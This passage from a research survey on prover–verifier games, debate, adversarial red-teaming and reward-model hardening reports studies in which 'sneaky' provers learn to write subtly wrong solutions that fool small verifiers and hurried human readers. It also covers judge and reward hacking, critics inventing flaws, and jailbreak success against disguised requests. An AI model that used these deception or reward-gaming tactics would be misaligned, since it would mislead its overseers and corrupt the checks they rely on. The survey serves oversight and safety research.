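| Both at once, then question | 1 | A sound check, or a verifier that ignores the prover |
| Verifier first, question at any later point | 2 | A sound check only |

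A verifier that already knows the question can score perfectly without learning to check anything, by always saying "yes" or always saying "no", whichever is right.

A prover that leads does best by revealing nothing. It always argues for yes, so its loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to yes. Suppose the true answer is yes for half of the questions. If the prover sends useful evidence, a good verifier puts p near 1 on those questions and near 0, say 0.01, on the others, so the prover's average loss is about 2.3 (with natural logarithms). If the prover sends noise, the verifier can do no better than p = 0.5 every time, and the loss is only 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this preference for noise "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much rubbish that nobody can tell what is true.

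Training with the verifier in the lead takes a lot of computation, because each change to the verifier has to account for how the prover will respond. In their experiments, Anil and colleagues instead trained both networks together and tested the result afterwards. In one task, the verifier had to determine whether a 10 × 10 image contained a plus sign of a certain color, but could see only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus sign. When there wasn't one, it sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier checked that patch and output "no".

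The verifier could have scored well in training without checking the claims, by learning some habit of the prover's that happened to accompany false ones. So the researchers froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by searching directly for messages the verifier would accept. It still rejected about 99% or more of the false claims, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them. These were toy problems, but the difference supports the claim that a checker needs practice against deception.

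*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that verifier-first equilibria correspond to sound checking only under restrictions that Anil and colleagues placed on the players' strategies. Without those restrictions, some problems have a sound protocol, but being an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be sound. Hammond and Adam-Day restore the correspondence by scoring the verifier on its worst case instead of its average and letting it question the prover over several rounds. A single message from the prover limits the game to problems in NP, while several rounds extend it to PSPACE, the class that debate reaches with two opponents.

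Their simplest example is checking whether two networks of dots and lines are the same apart from layout. The verifier picks a random dot in one network and asks the prover for the matching dot in the other. The verifier can't run this test if the prover can send only one message and must send it before hearing the question.

A verifier needs to be trained only when a problem lacks an exact mathematical definition. For problems that have one, theorists have already written protocols with proofs of soundness. MERLIN-BENCH, the benchmark in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), uses language-model agents as provers in such protocols.

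### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, first rewarded a model only for correct final answers to grade-school word problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking less optimized ones.

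The researchers then tried a version of the game in which a verifier judges whole solutions. Both players came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The data were a standard set of grade-school problems plus 100,000 synthetic ones. Half of the problems went to the prover and half to the verifier, so the two never trained on the same problem. Each round had three steps:

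1. A fresh copy of the small model learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. In the first round, the incorrect solutions were the prover's ordinary mistakes.
2. A fresh copy of the large model learned to write solutions, with a prompt that assigned it either the helpful or the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt asked for a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid.
3. Once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones, training stopped, and samples from both went into the verifier's data for the next round.

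Only the data carried over from one round to the next.

Each solution's reward depended on how its score compared with the average for that problem and role. A solution that scored below average got −1, whatever its answer. A solution that scored above average got a reward equal to its margin over the average if its answer suited the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky), and a penalty of the same size if it didn't.

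A more obvious reward worked less well. It was a fixed penalty when the answer didn't suit the role, and the verifier's score otherwise. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly drifted into different styles, so the verifier could succeed by recognizing the style without learning to check the mathematics. Anil and colleagues had worried about this kind of "tell". To test for it, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. Under the more obvious reward, the classifier could tell the roles apart throughout, whereas under the first reward its accuracy fell from almost perfect at the end of round one to close to chance by the last round.

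OpenAI's examples show how the sneaky prover's errors changed over the rounds. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as three-year-old Aliya, so the father is 45. In round one, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By round three, it misread the question instead, multiplying Aliya's age by five rather than three. The remaining steps were consistent with that mistake, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. When GPT-4 graded small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average portion became sounder over the rounds while the worst portion stayed bad, as one would expect if a solution now contained a single error but was otherwise good.

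The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role, or that only tried to maximize the verifier's score. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute remained exploitable until round four. The attackers were the same kind of model as the prover, so we can't tell from these results how the verifiers would fare against a stronger one.

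### What readers in a hurry could check

The small verifier was a stand-in for people, so the researchers tested whether people benefited too. In the main study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution. They checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the starting model, which solved far fewer problems.

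Kirchner and colleagues also report in their abstract that people became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. The evidence for this is much weaker, since it comes from a pilot with ten readers, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. They call the pilot potentially flawed because learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Learning should have made readers better in later rounds, so fatigue is the more serious worry. The same readers showed no significant change over three rounds of a different training scheme, which is slight evidence against fatigue.

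The decline is still plausible, and it would count both for and against the method. If errors that get past a small model also get past people, the model is a reasonable stand-in for them, as the method requires. But the verifier gets new training after every round, while the human reader gets none. Kirchner and colleagues call outputs legible to humans if people accept the correct ones and aren't fooled by similar-looking incorrect ones. The pilot's evidence suggests that the game made people more likely to accept correct outputs but also easier to fool with incorrect ones.

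Because one network plays both roles, anyone who deploys the helpful prover also deploys weights that were trained to write convincing errors. If the network ever acts as the sneaky prover after deployment, readers who have come to trust its clear style may be easier to mislead. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training a strong prover to mislead a weak verifier may produce systems that manipulate people. The trained verifier would offer some protection, but only to readers who consult it instead of relying on their own impression. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a better use for the sneaky prover, which is to generate flawed solutions for training critics.

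### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, training with the game produced about half the improvement of training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

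Part of the reason is that the model works out the answer in the same solution that has to convince the verifier, so it can't use reasoning that helps it but confuses the reader. Another possible reason is that both prover roles shared one network. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because the same weights were learning to give wrong answers in the other role.

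Newer reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer, show a milder version of the same tension. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 sets of notes from 12 open models. They gave a much weaker model longer and longer opening portions of each set and recorded how often it could reach the right answer. More accurate models tended to write notes that helped the weaker model less, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its notes ranked eleventh for usefulness.

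The paper's abstract makes too strong a claim when it states that notes from the highest-performing models rank lowest. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth for accuracy and third for usefulness. Both models' notes were long and repetitive, so a weak reader may have to read a lot to get help from them.

### Separating the solver from the translator

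Kirchner and colleagues suggested a remedy in which one model works out the answer by any method and a second turns the result into a readable proof. They expected this to preserve accuracy. They also worried that training pressure on the working notes could teach a model to hide its intentions in them.

Kim and Lee built a version of this. They first trained a solver to give correct answers and froze it. A translator, again in two roles, rewrote the solver's work for a small verifier. The faithful translator had to end with the solver's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The sneaky translator was given the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B, which are both small and dated.

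The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the faithful translator 56.9%, so the tax nearly disappeared. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. In Kim and Lee's reproduction of the ordinary game, accuracy rose from 9.6% to only 22.3%.

That last comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The reproduced game kept about a quarter of the improvement from correctness-only training, whereas OpenAI's kept half. The reproduction used a different training algorithm and different models, and it stopped in round four because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Kim and Lee add that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of the loss. If so, a private scratchpad might recover some of the accuracy without a separate translator.

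Keeping the solver's accuracy also means keeping its mistakes, so the translator had to write up the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of the total. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator earns more when the verifier believes these answers. In the actual training, Kim and Lee instead reduced the translator's reward when it made a wrong answer unusually convincing. The verifier still has to catch any wrong answers that get through.

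The larger gap is that no people took part, so nobody knows whether the translations are easier for humans to check. One printed example gives reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation works out 42 and 126 and then states the answer, 168. The sneaky translation has the same two steps and answers 126. Kim and Lee describe the faithful version as getting straight to the point, but it leaves out the addition, the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

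### Finding labels for harder problems

All of this relies on problems with known answers. In harder mathematics, science and programming, a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning, and proofs have no final answer to compare with a known one. Recent projects have found several ways to get correctness labels in these cases.

For software, tests can supply the true labels. Hammond and Adam-Day took human-written solutions to programming problems and had a model insert a subtle bug in some of them, with a median change of seven characters. Each buggy program had to fail at least one test. GPT-4o served as the provers and GPT-4o-mini as the verifiers. After eight rounds of training, the verifiers that could question a prover were about 11% more accurate than one that had trained alone. Part of that gap came from a weak baseline, though. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's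 guesses in its training data with the true labels, the lone verifier also improved a great deal.

Another method labels a step as wrong if it stops a solver from reaching the right answer. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a "sneaky generator" to alter one step in a correct solution to a mathematics problem. A solver then tried several times to finish the problem from the original step and from the altered one. If its success rate fell from at least 75% to zero, the altered step counted as wrong. A critic trained against these steps improved from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. Nobody had to label the new steps by hand, but the method still needs correct final answers to measure the solver's success, and the generator and critic had both first learned from steps people had labeled.

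The researchers also found that the opponents should be well matched, because a generator that always loses produces few errors worth learning from. The critic improved faster than the generator, so they paired the new generator with the old critic for the second round.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), a generator corrupts a step in a worked solution, and a program decides whether the result is wrong by comparing its numbers, terms and operations with the reference. The checker trains on errors from both current and past generators so that it can still catch the older kinds. The researchers report that the trained checker beat the best rival by an average of 3.4 percentage points when guiding other models through mathematics problems, but a plain average of the scores in their main comparison gives about 2.3. The small improvements carried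 over to college science problems, where the gains for two models were 1.7 and 1.2 points, although the checker had trained only on mathematics.

Full proofs may have no reference to check against. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and a verifier learned to match their scores. A generator then learned to write proofs that the verifier would rate highly, and its harder cases were added to the verifier's training. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score while inventing a flaw to justify it. The researchers added a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws were real, and the rated quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

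In the last two rounds, automated labeling replaced the mathematicians. The system analyzed each new proof many times and accepted a reported flaw only if most of several further checks confirmed it. If no analysis turned up a genuine flaw, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, and the final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. This is the most impressive result in this line of work and the closest to working without known answers, and the method uses no sneaky prover. The risk is that if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof enters the training data as correct and the verifier learns to accept the flaw.

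Training a generator and a verifier together without setting them against each other carries a different risk. *$V_1$* (2026), which trains one model to both write solutions and compare them, describes an "empty solution loop". If the verifier earns reward for judging pairs of wrong solutions, the model can learn to write empty ones because they are easy to judge.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) has off-the-shelf models play prover and verifier on expert science questions without training them, and uses the verdict to decide which answers to withhold. This needs no labels, but the verifier doesn't learn from the attempts to fool it, which was the point of the original game.

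### A verifier that resembles its reader

The verifier also has to be the right size. Kirchner and colleagues got good results when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers can't rule out that poor settings caused either problem, but they suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

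It matters more whether the verifier has the same weaknesses as the people who will read the solutions. Roytburg and colleagues found that their ranking of models hardly changed when they swapped one weak model for another, with correlations of about 0.9, so a solution written for one small model will probably suit others. But a prover can evidently learn to satisfy a small model without becoming any clearer to people. In the same flawed pilot, Kirchner and colleagues tested a simpler scheme in which the prover had no assigned role and was trained only to satisfy the verifier. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but human readers got no better at checking the solutions.

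Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write legible solutions to problems with known answers will also write legibly on subjects where the answers aren't known. They couldn't test this because they trained on a single set of school problems. Some judgments may also be impossible to justify in any written proof. Most people can recognize a friend's face, for example, but couldn't explain to a stranger how they do it.

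## Red-team models and generator–discriminator training

The generative adversarial network (GAN), used in image generation, is a well-known forerunner of prover–verifier games. It also trains two models against each other, a generator that makes fake images and a discriminator that tries to detect them, but its designers want to keep the generator after training.

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator makes samples from random noise, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each side's progress forces the other to improve, until nobody can tell the counterfeits from genuine notes.

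### The discriminator's best guess

The two networks play a minimax game, in which one player tries to raise a number and the other tries to lower it:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

Here x is a real sample, G(z) is the sample the generator makes from noise z, D gives the probability that a sample is real, and E is the average. The discriminator raises V by giving real samples high probabilities and generated samples low ones. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing samples to which the discriminator gives high probabilities.

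Suppose the generator stays fixed for a moment. Let p_data(x) be how often a sample x occurs in the real data and p_g(x) how often the generator produces it. The discriminator needs the value y that maximizes p_data(x) log y + p_g(x) log(1 − y). Setting the derivative to zero gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

If an image is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, the best discriminator gives it a 0.75 probability of being real. The generator gains by producing that image more often, which pulls the probability down towards 0.5. Once the generator matches the data exactly, the discriminator gives every sample a probability of 0.5, and V equals log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the lowest V a generator can reach against the best discriminator, and that only a generator that matches the data exactly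 can reach it.

### Why an overseer must not end up guessing

An image generator is meant to produce images that look like real photographs, so the ideal result is a discriminator that can only guess which images are real. The designers then no longer need the discriminator.

An overseer has to remain able to detect bad outputs. Suppose the "real" samples are correct solutions and the "generated" ones are wrong solutions written to look correct. A verifier that gives both a probability of 1/2 can no longer distinguish them. Each round of Kirchner and colleagues' training ended near this point, and they could train a better verifier for the next round only because they had known answers with which to identify the wrong solutions.

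GAN designers don't need people to write the labels, since they already know which images came from a camera. But the labels record only where a sample came from, so a discriminator trained on human essays might accept an essay full of human mistakes and reject a correct one in an unusual style. For tasks beyond human ability, there may be no genuine examples to collect.

Real examples, where they exist, can help keep a judge accurate. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video generator that trains against a reward model, which scores its output. If the reward model stays fixed, the generator can drift towards videos unlike those the reward model learned to score, and exploit mistakenly high scores. The researchers therefore keep retraining the reward model on real videos and the generator's latest samples. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), warns that retraining alone isn't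 enough, because a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that preserve a shared error. It recommends tying the evaluator to preferences from outside the loop or exposing it to rigorous competition.

### Cycling and collapse

The proof that a GAN can learn to copy its data distribution perfectly assumes that the generator can represent any distribution and that training changes the generator's distribution directly. In practice, training adjusts a network's weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that their proofs don't apply in that case. This gap remains because the classical conditions for global convergence don't hold for neural networks, according to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

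One possible failure is cycling. Suppose one player controls a number a and tries to lower a × b, while the other controls b and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is a = b = 0. If they start elsewhere and both repeatedly take a small step in the direction that helps them at that moment, they circle the equilibrium and slowly drift away from it. Similarly, an attacker can return to an old trick that the defender has forgotten how to stop.

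Another failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "the Helvetica scenario" and warn that it can occur if the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator.

### Early red teaming with language models

A red-team model resembles a generator whose target is another AI system. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model wrote questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Before any special training, the red-team model wrote 500,000 questions, and the classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies, or 18,444.

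The researchers then trained the red-team model to provoke offensive replies. It succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word, because it had settled on one pattern that worked. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model kept the questions more varied, but fewer of them succeeded.

Perez and colleagues suggested fixes for the failures they found but didn't retrain the chatbot, so the failures remained. They also warned that a red-team model can find only the failures its classifier detects. A hate-speech classifier won't detect misinformation, for example. Human attackers also seemed to try different kinds of questions. In an existing collection of human-written questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the questions from any red-team model.

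In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to fix the failures that red-teaming finds. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury. According to *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022), the researchers originally aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced such a continuation, but they did not achieve this.

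People did most of the attacking because the researchers hadn't managed to train a language model to do it. In the first round, contractors wrote examples that fooled the classifier. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and in the third, contractors wrote more with the help of an editing tool. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the new examples.

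Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. The training helped, but 26 minutes of one person's effort is a low barrier for a system that should never fail.

On ordinary stories, the training made no measurable difference. The original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages, and the later ones missed 2 or 3. All of them used a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages. A developer who looked only at this test would conclude the original classifier was as good as the final one.

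Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of its remaining flaws had probably been there from the start and were not found in three rounds of attack. The failures became milder, though. In the worst of ten examples that fooled the original classifier, a character had lost a hand, whereas the worst for the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier.

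### Training the attacker and the defender together

Perez and colleagues had suggested training a red-team model and its target jointly, as in a GAN, and several groups now do this. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles. The model rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious, then answers them as the defender. A separate judge model labels the requests and answers. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

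In an idealized version of this game, the defender provably answers every request safely at a Nash equilibrium. If some request produced a harmful answer, the attacker would send it every time, and the defender would do better by always refusing. But "safe" here only means that the judge model rates the answer as safe, and the proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after training. X-Teaming is an outside attack system that plans its approach over several turns.

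| Model | Plain harmful requests | Disguised harmful requests | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.2% → 0.5% | 86.6% → 53.9% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.7% → 0.2% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.2% → 0.0% | 74.2% → 37.2% | 76% → 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% → 0.3% | 67.5% → 21.4% | Not reported |

The paper's abstract reports safety improvements of "up to 95%", which matches the result for plain requests to Llama, but those rarely succeeded to begin with. The gains against disguised requests are proportionally smaller but more important, although X-Teaming attacks still usually succeeded.

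The defender learned more from an attacker that adapted during training than from a fixed set of attacks. Disguised requests succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 50.5% of the time after training on fixed attacks, compared with 37.2% after self-play. Self-play also made the attacker's tactics more varied. Against a fixed defender, the attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Self-play pushes the attacker toward new tactics as the defender learns to stop the old ones.

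Other groups use separate models and try to keep the two sides balanced. In *MAGIC* (2026), each side trains in turn while the other stays frozen. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes training the attacker beforehand so that the defender doesn't dominate. *DACE* (November 2026) addresses both collapse and cycling by rewarding the attacker for covering new strategies and by mixing old attacks into the defender's training so that the defender doesn't forget them.

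Red-team models can also exploit the model that scores them, which is called judge hacking. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026), an attacker's reward kept rising while its prompts gradually lost the harmful requests they were supposed to contain. One prompt was supposed to ask for a social security number but contained only formatting rules, and the evaluator still gave the attacker a high reward. Developers who trusted such an evaluator would collect failures that aren't real, and might think their attacker was improving when it was getting worse.

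### Hardening a reward model

When the defender is a reward model, the attacker writes bad answers that get high scores, and the developers need some way to know that the answers are bad. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model to identify them. The attacker gets the highest reward for answers that the defender rates highly and the second model rates very low. The researchers pair each of these answers with an ordinary answer, mark the ordinary one as better, and add the pair to the defender's training data without needing human labels.

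The attacker worked well against three leading reward models of the time. In samples of about 50 answer pairs per model, human judges confirmed that it had fooled Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B every time, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward 83% of the time and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward 79% of the time. Some flaws were crude; the largest model, for instance, gave high scores to answers without punctuation.

For the repair, Bukharin and colleagues trained a smaller reward model with about 1,000 of the attacker's answers. A chatbot could then train against it for two to three times as many steps before falling below its starting quality. The reward model's score on a standard test rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, and in a simulated setting the best chatbot was only slightly better than before. The repair mainly delayed the point at which training went wrong, and the whole process used about three times as much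 computation.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that the reward model with the strongest adversarial training did worse than the ordinary one on held-out data, yet a language-model judge preferred the chatbots trained with it. A developer who selects reward models by accuracy alone may therefore discard the more robust one.

The automatic labels work because the attacker's answers are strange. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for the attacker's answers. Strong disagreement was therefore a good sign that an attacker's answer was bad. This means the method suits gibberish better than a plausible argument with one false step. It also misses any bad answer that both reward models score highly, which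 is a case of correlated errors.

### Checking the verifier's objections

A checker can report flaws that don't exist as well as miss real ones. To stop the proof verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 from inventing flaws, Shao and colleagues multiplied two rewards, one for the accuracy of the score it gives a proof and one for the quality of its objections, as rated by a second checker. If the second checker gives the objections zero, the verifier's reward is zero, however accurate its score.

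The second checker could also be wrong, and so could a third that checked it. Shao and colleagues addressed this by training the second checker on mathematicians' ratings of a set of the verifier's analyses. Its task is also easier than the verifier's, because confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out takes less skill than finding it. The reported rise in the quality of the analyses is somewhat weak evidence, because the second checker produced the scores and the verifier had been trained to score well with it.

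The second checker looks only at the flaws the verifier reports, so it can catch false alarms but not flaws the verifier missed. To catch those, the system repeats the search. On the hardest problems, it analyzed each proof 64 times and accepted a proof if all 64 analyses passed it. If each analysis had an independent 5% chance of detecting a certain flaw, all 64 would miss it about 4% of the time. But all the analyses came from the model that wrote the proof, and repetition doesn't help if that model can't detect the flaw at all.

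Experts who graded the final proofs found that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On competition problems it didn't solve, it could usually identify the real flaws in its own proofs. It needed special training to do this. Before that training, when the proof generator had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

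### When the attacker stops winning

Bukharin and colleagues ended their adversarial training after two rounds because the attack no longer worked. This could mean either that the reward model had few flaws left or that the attacker couldn't find the ones that remained. For example, if a reward model has 100 flaws and the attacker can find only 60 of them, the attack will stop working once the developers repair those 60, even though 40 flaws remain.

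This gap was wide in Liu and colleagues' experiments. During training, the defender's answers to its own attacker became harmless nearly 100% of the time. Yet the disguised requests in the table, which came from an outside collection, still succeeded between 21% and 54% of the time, even though the attacker's starting requests came from the same collection.

Ziegler and colleagues saw the same thing with human attackers. Against the later classifiers, the contractors mostly found borderline cases, which suggested that only minor flaws remained. The researchers then attacked the classifiers themselves, using the same tool but different rules of thumb, and found passages describing direct injuries that the classifiers missed.

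A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed attack is evidence only about attacks of that kind. Random testing supports firmer conclusions about ordinary use, but it needs very large samples when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million cases, a developer needs about three million random tests without a failure. Ziegler and colleagues tested about 100,000 passages, and their best classifiers missed two injuries. At that rate, 100 million passages would contain about 2,000 missed injuries. Even a sample of 100,000 can't reliably distinguish a classifier that misses two injuries per 100,000 passages from one that misses three.

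Developers can learn more by changing the attacker than by running the old one for longer. Attackers that took no part in the training are a better test, especially if they work differently. Measuring the time needed to find the next failure also helps, and it revealed an improvement in Ziegler and colleagues' classifier that the ordinary test had missed. Rewarding an attacker for variety, as in *DACE*, should help too, although the reward can cover only the kinds of strategy its designers thought to include.

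A defender may not need to see every attack if its defenses generalize. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a "hacker" to exploit a frozen reward model and an "auditor" to recognize exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. However, hacking also generalized. A hacker trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic, although its training had not directly rewarded sycophancy.

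## The case that competition makes the judge easier to mislead

Sceptics of debate argue that rewarding AI systems for winning a judge's verdict teaches them to win, and telling the truth is only one way to do that. They think adding a rival leaves the judge facing two skilled persuaders instead of one.

### What a contest rewards

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs its debaters to treat winning as their primary objective, to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic, and never to concede.

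The reward can have the same effect without such instructions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a fixed judge voted eight times on each solution to a mathematics problem. The proposer's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic got the rest. An objection that changed two votes from accept to reject raised the critic's reward by 0.25, whether the error was real or invented. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and criticize only material flaws, but after training they nitpicked just as much as critics told to attack.

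A contest can still favor the truth if real errors are easier to demonstrate than invented ones. Skeptics doubt that judges reliably notice the difference. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which rhetorical tricks moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

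*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) provides evidence for both sides. On subjective questions, models tended to favor the position that matched the judge's beliefs, as one would expect of sycophantic models. Arguments that went against a model's own beliefs also tended to get higher quality ratings. But models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which the paper counts as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That support is limited because a model's sincere belief about a subjective question may not be correct.

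### When the judge can't check the objection

The judge needs a critic because it can't check the proposer's answer. But the critic's objection concerns the same subject and may be just as hard to check, which would leave the judge with two claims it can't assess instead of one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five pairs of models on programming problems and abstract puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model served as both proposer and critic, and the weaker one judged. The comparison was consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge unopposed. Adding a critic helped in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two.

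In the two pairs without a benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked claims much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarize. This supports the sceptics' worry that a competing critic can make a judge less careful. But the judge's score changed by only +1.4 and −0.2 points in those pairs, so the results don't show that the critic did harm. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

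### A proof that competition guarantees nothing

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, make the sceptical case formally. They treat debate as cheap talk, a game in which sending a message doesn't itself lower a player's payoff, and payoffs don't depend on whether the message is true. The players can settle into an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and the judge ignores them, as in the earlier example of a verifier that tosses a coin. The judge then does no better than without a debate.

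The proof leaves out anything that the judge can check for itself. In the prime-counting debate, the judge tested the last claim directly, so a debater with a false count lost no matter what it said. The cheap-talk model fits best when the judge can check almost nothing.

Chen and colleagues also prove that collaborative debate has an error rate at least as low as competitive debate. But they compare the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate. They also define the collaborating debaters' payoff as the information their messages give about the right answer, so the theorem assumes that these debaters already aim to inform the judge. It doesn't show how to train systems that do.

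Their experiments are more persuasive. Models had to spot errors in GPT-4's answers. The researchers scored them out of 100 with a measure that penalizes missed errors more than false alarms. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini averaged 81.0 alone and Llama-3.1-70B averaged 77.3 alone. When the two debated competitively, the score fell to 62.1 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 71.0 with Llama as judge. A collaborative version scored about 83 with either judge. Competing debaters more often invented evidence and made overconfident claims.

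Part of the gap came from the rules. The competitive version made one debater deny an error even when both models had spotted it, while the collaborative version skipped the discussion whenever the models agreed. Letting the competitive version skip discussion in those cases too improved its scores, but it still scored lower than the collaborative version.

### Competition under restrictive rules

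A milder claim is that competition helps only under restrictive rules. Developers should look for better rules if only this claim is right, but give up on contests if the strong claim is right. Chen and colleagues' proof supports the milder claim, because it shows that competition does not guarantee a benefit, and they accept that a contest can also reach an informative equilibrium.

Kenton and colleagues' results also fit the milder claim. Without a word limit, their critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. With a limit of up to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for longer than it did without a critic, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim.

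Restrictions have a cost, however, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

Rules can also remove much of the competition. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, and both could win. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about a critic of this kind, called the design "a scaffolded grader" and argued that researchers need to test the adversarial setting. If the commenter is right, the gains in three of the five pairs are better evidence that a second opinion helps the judge than that competition does.

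### Letting two systems settle their disagreement

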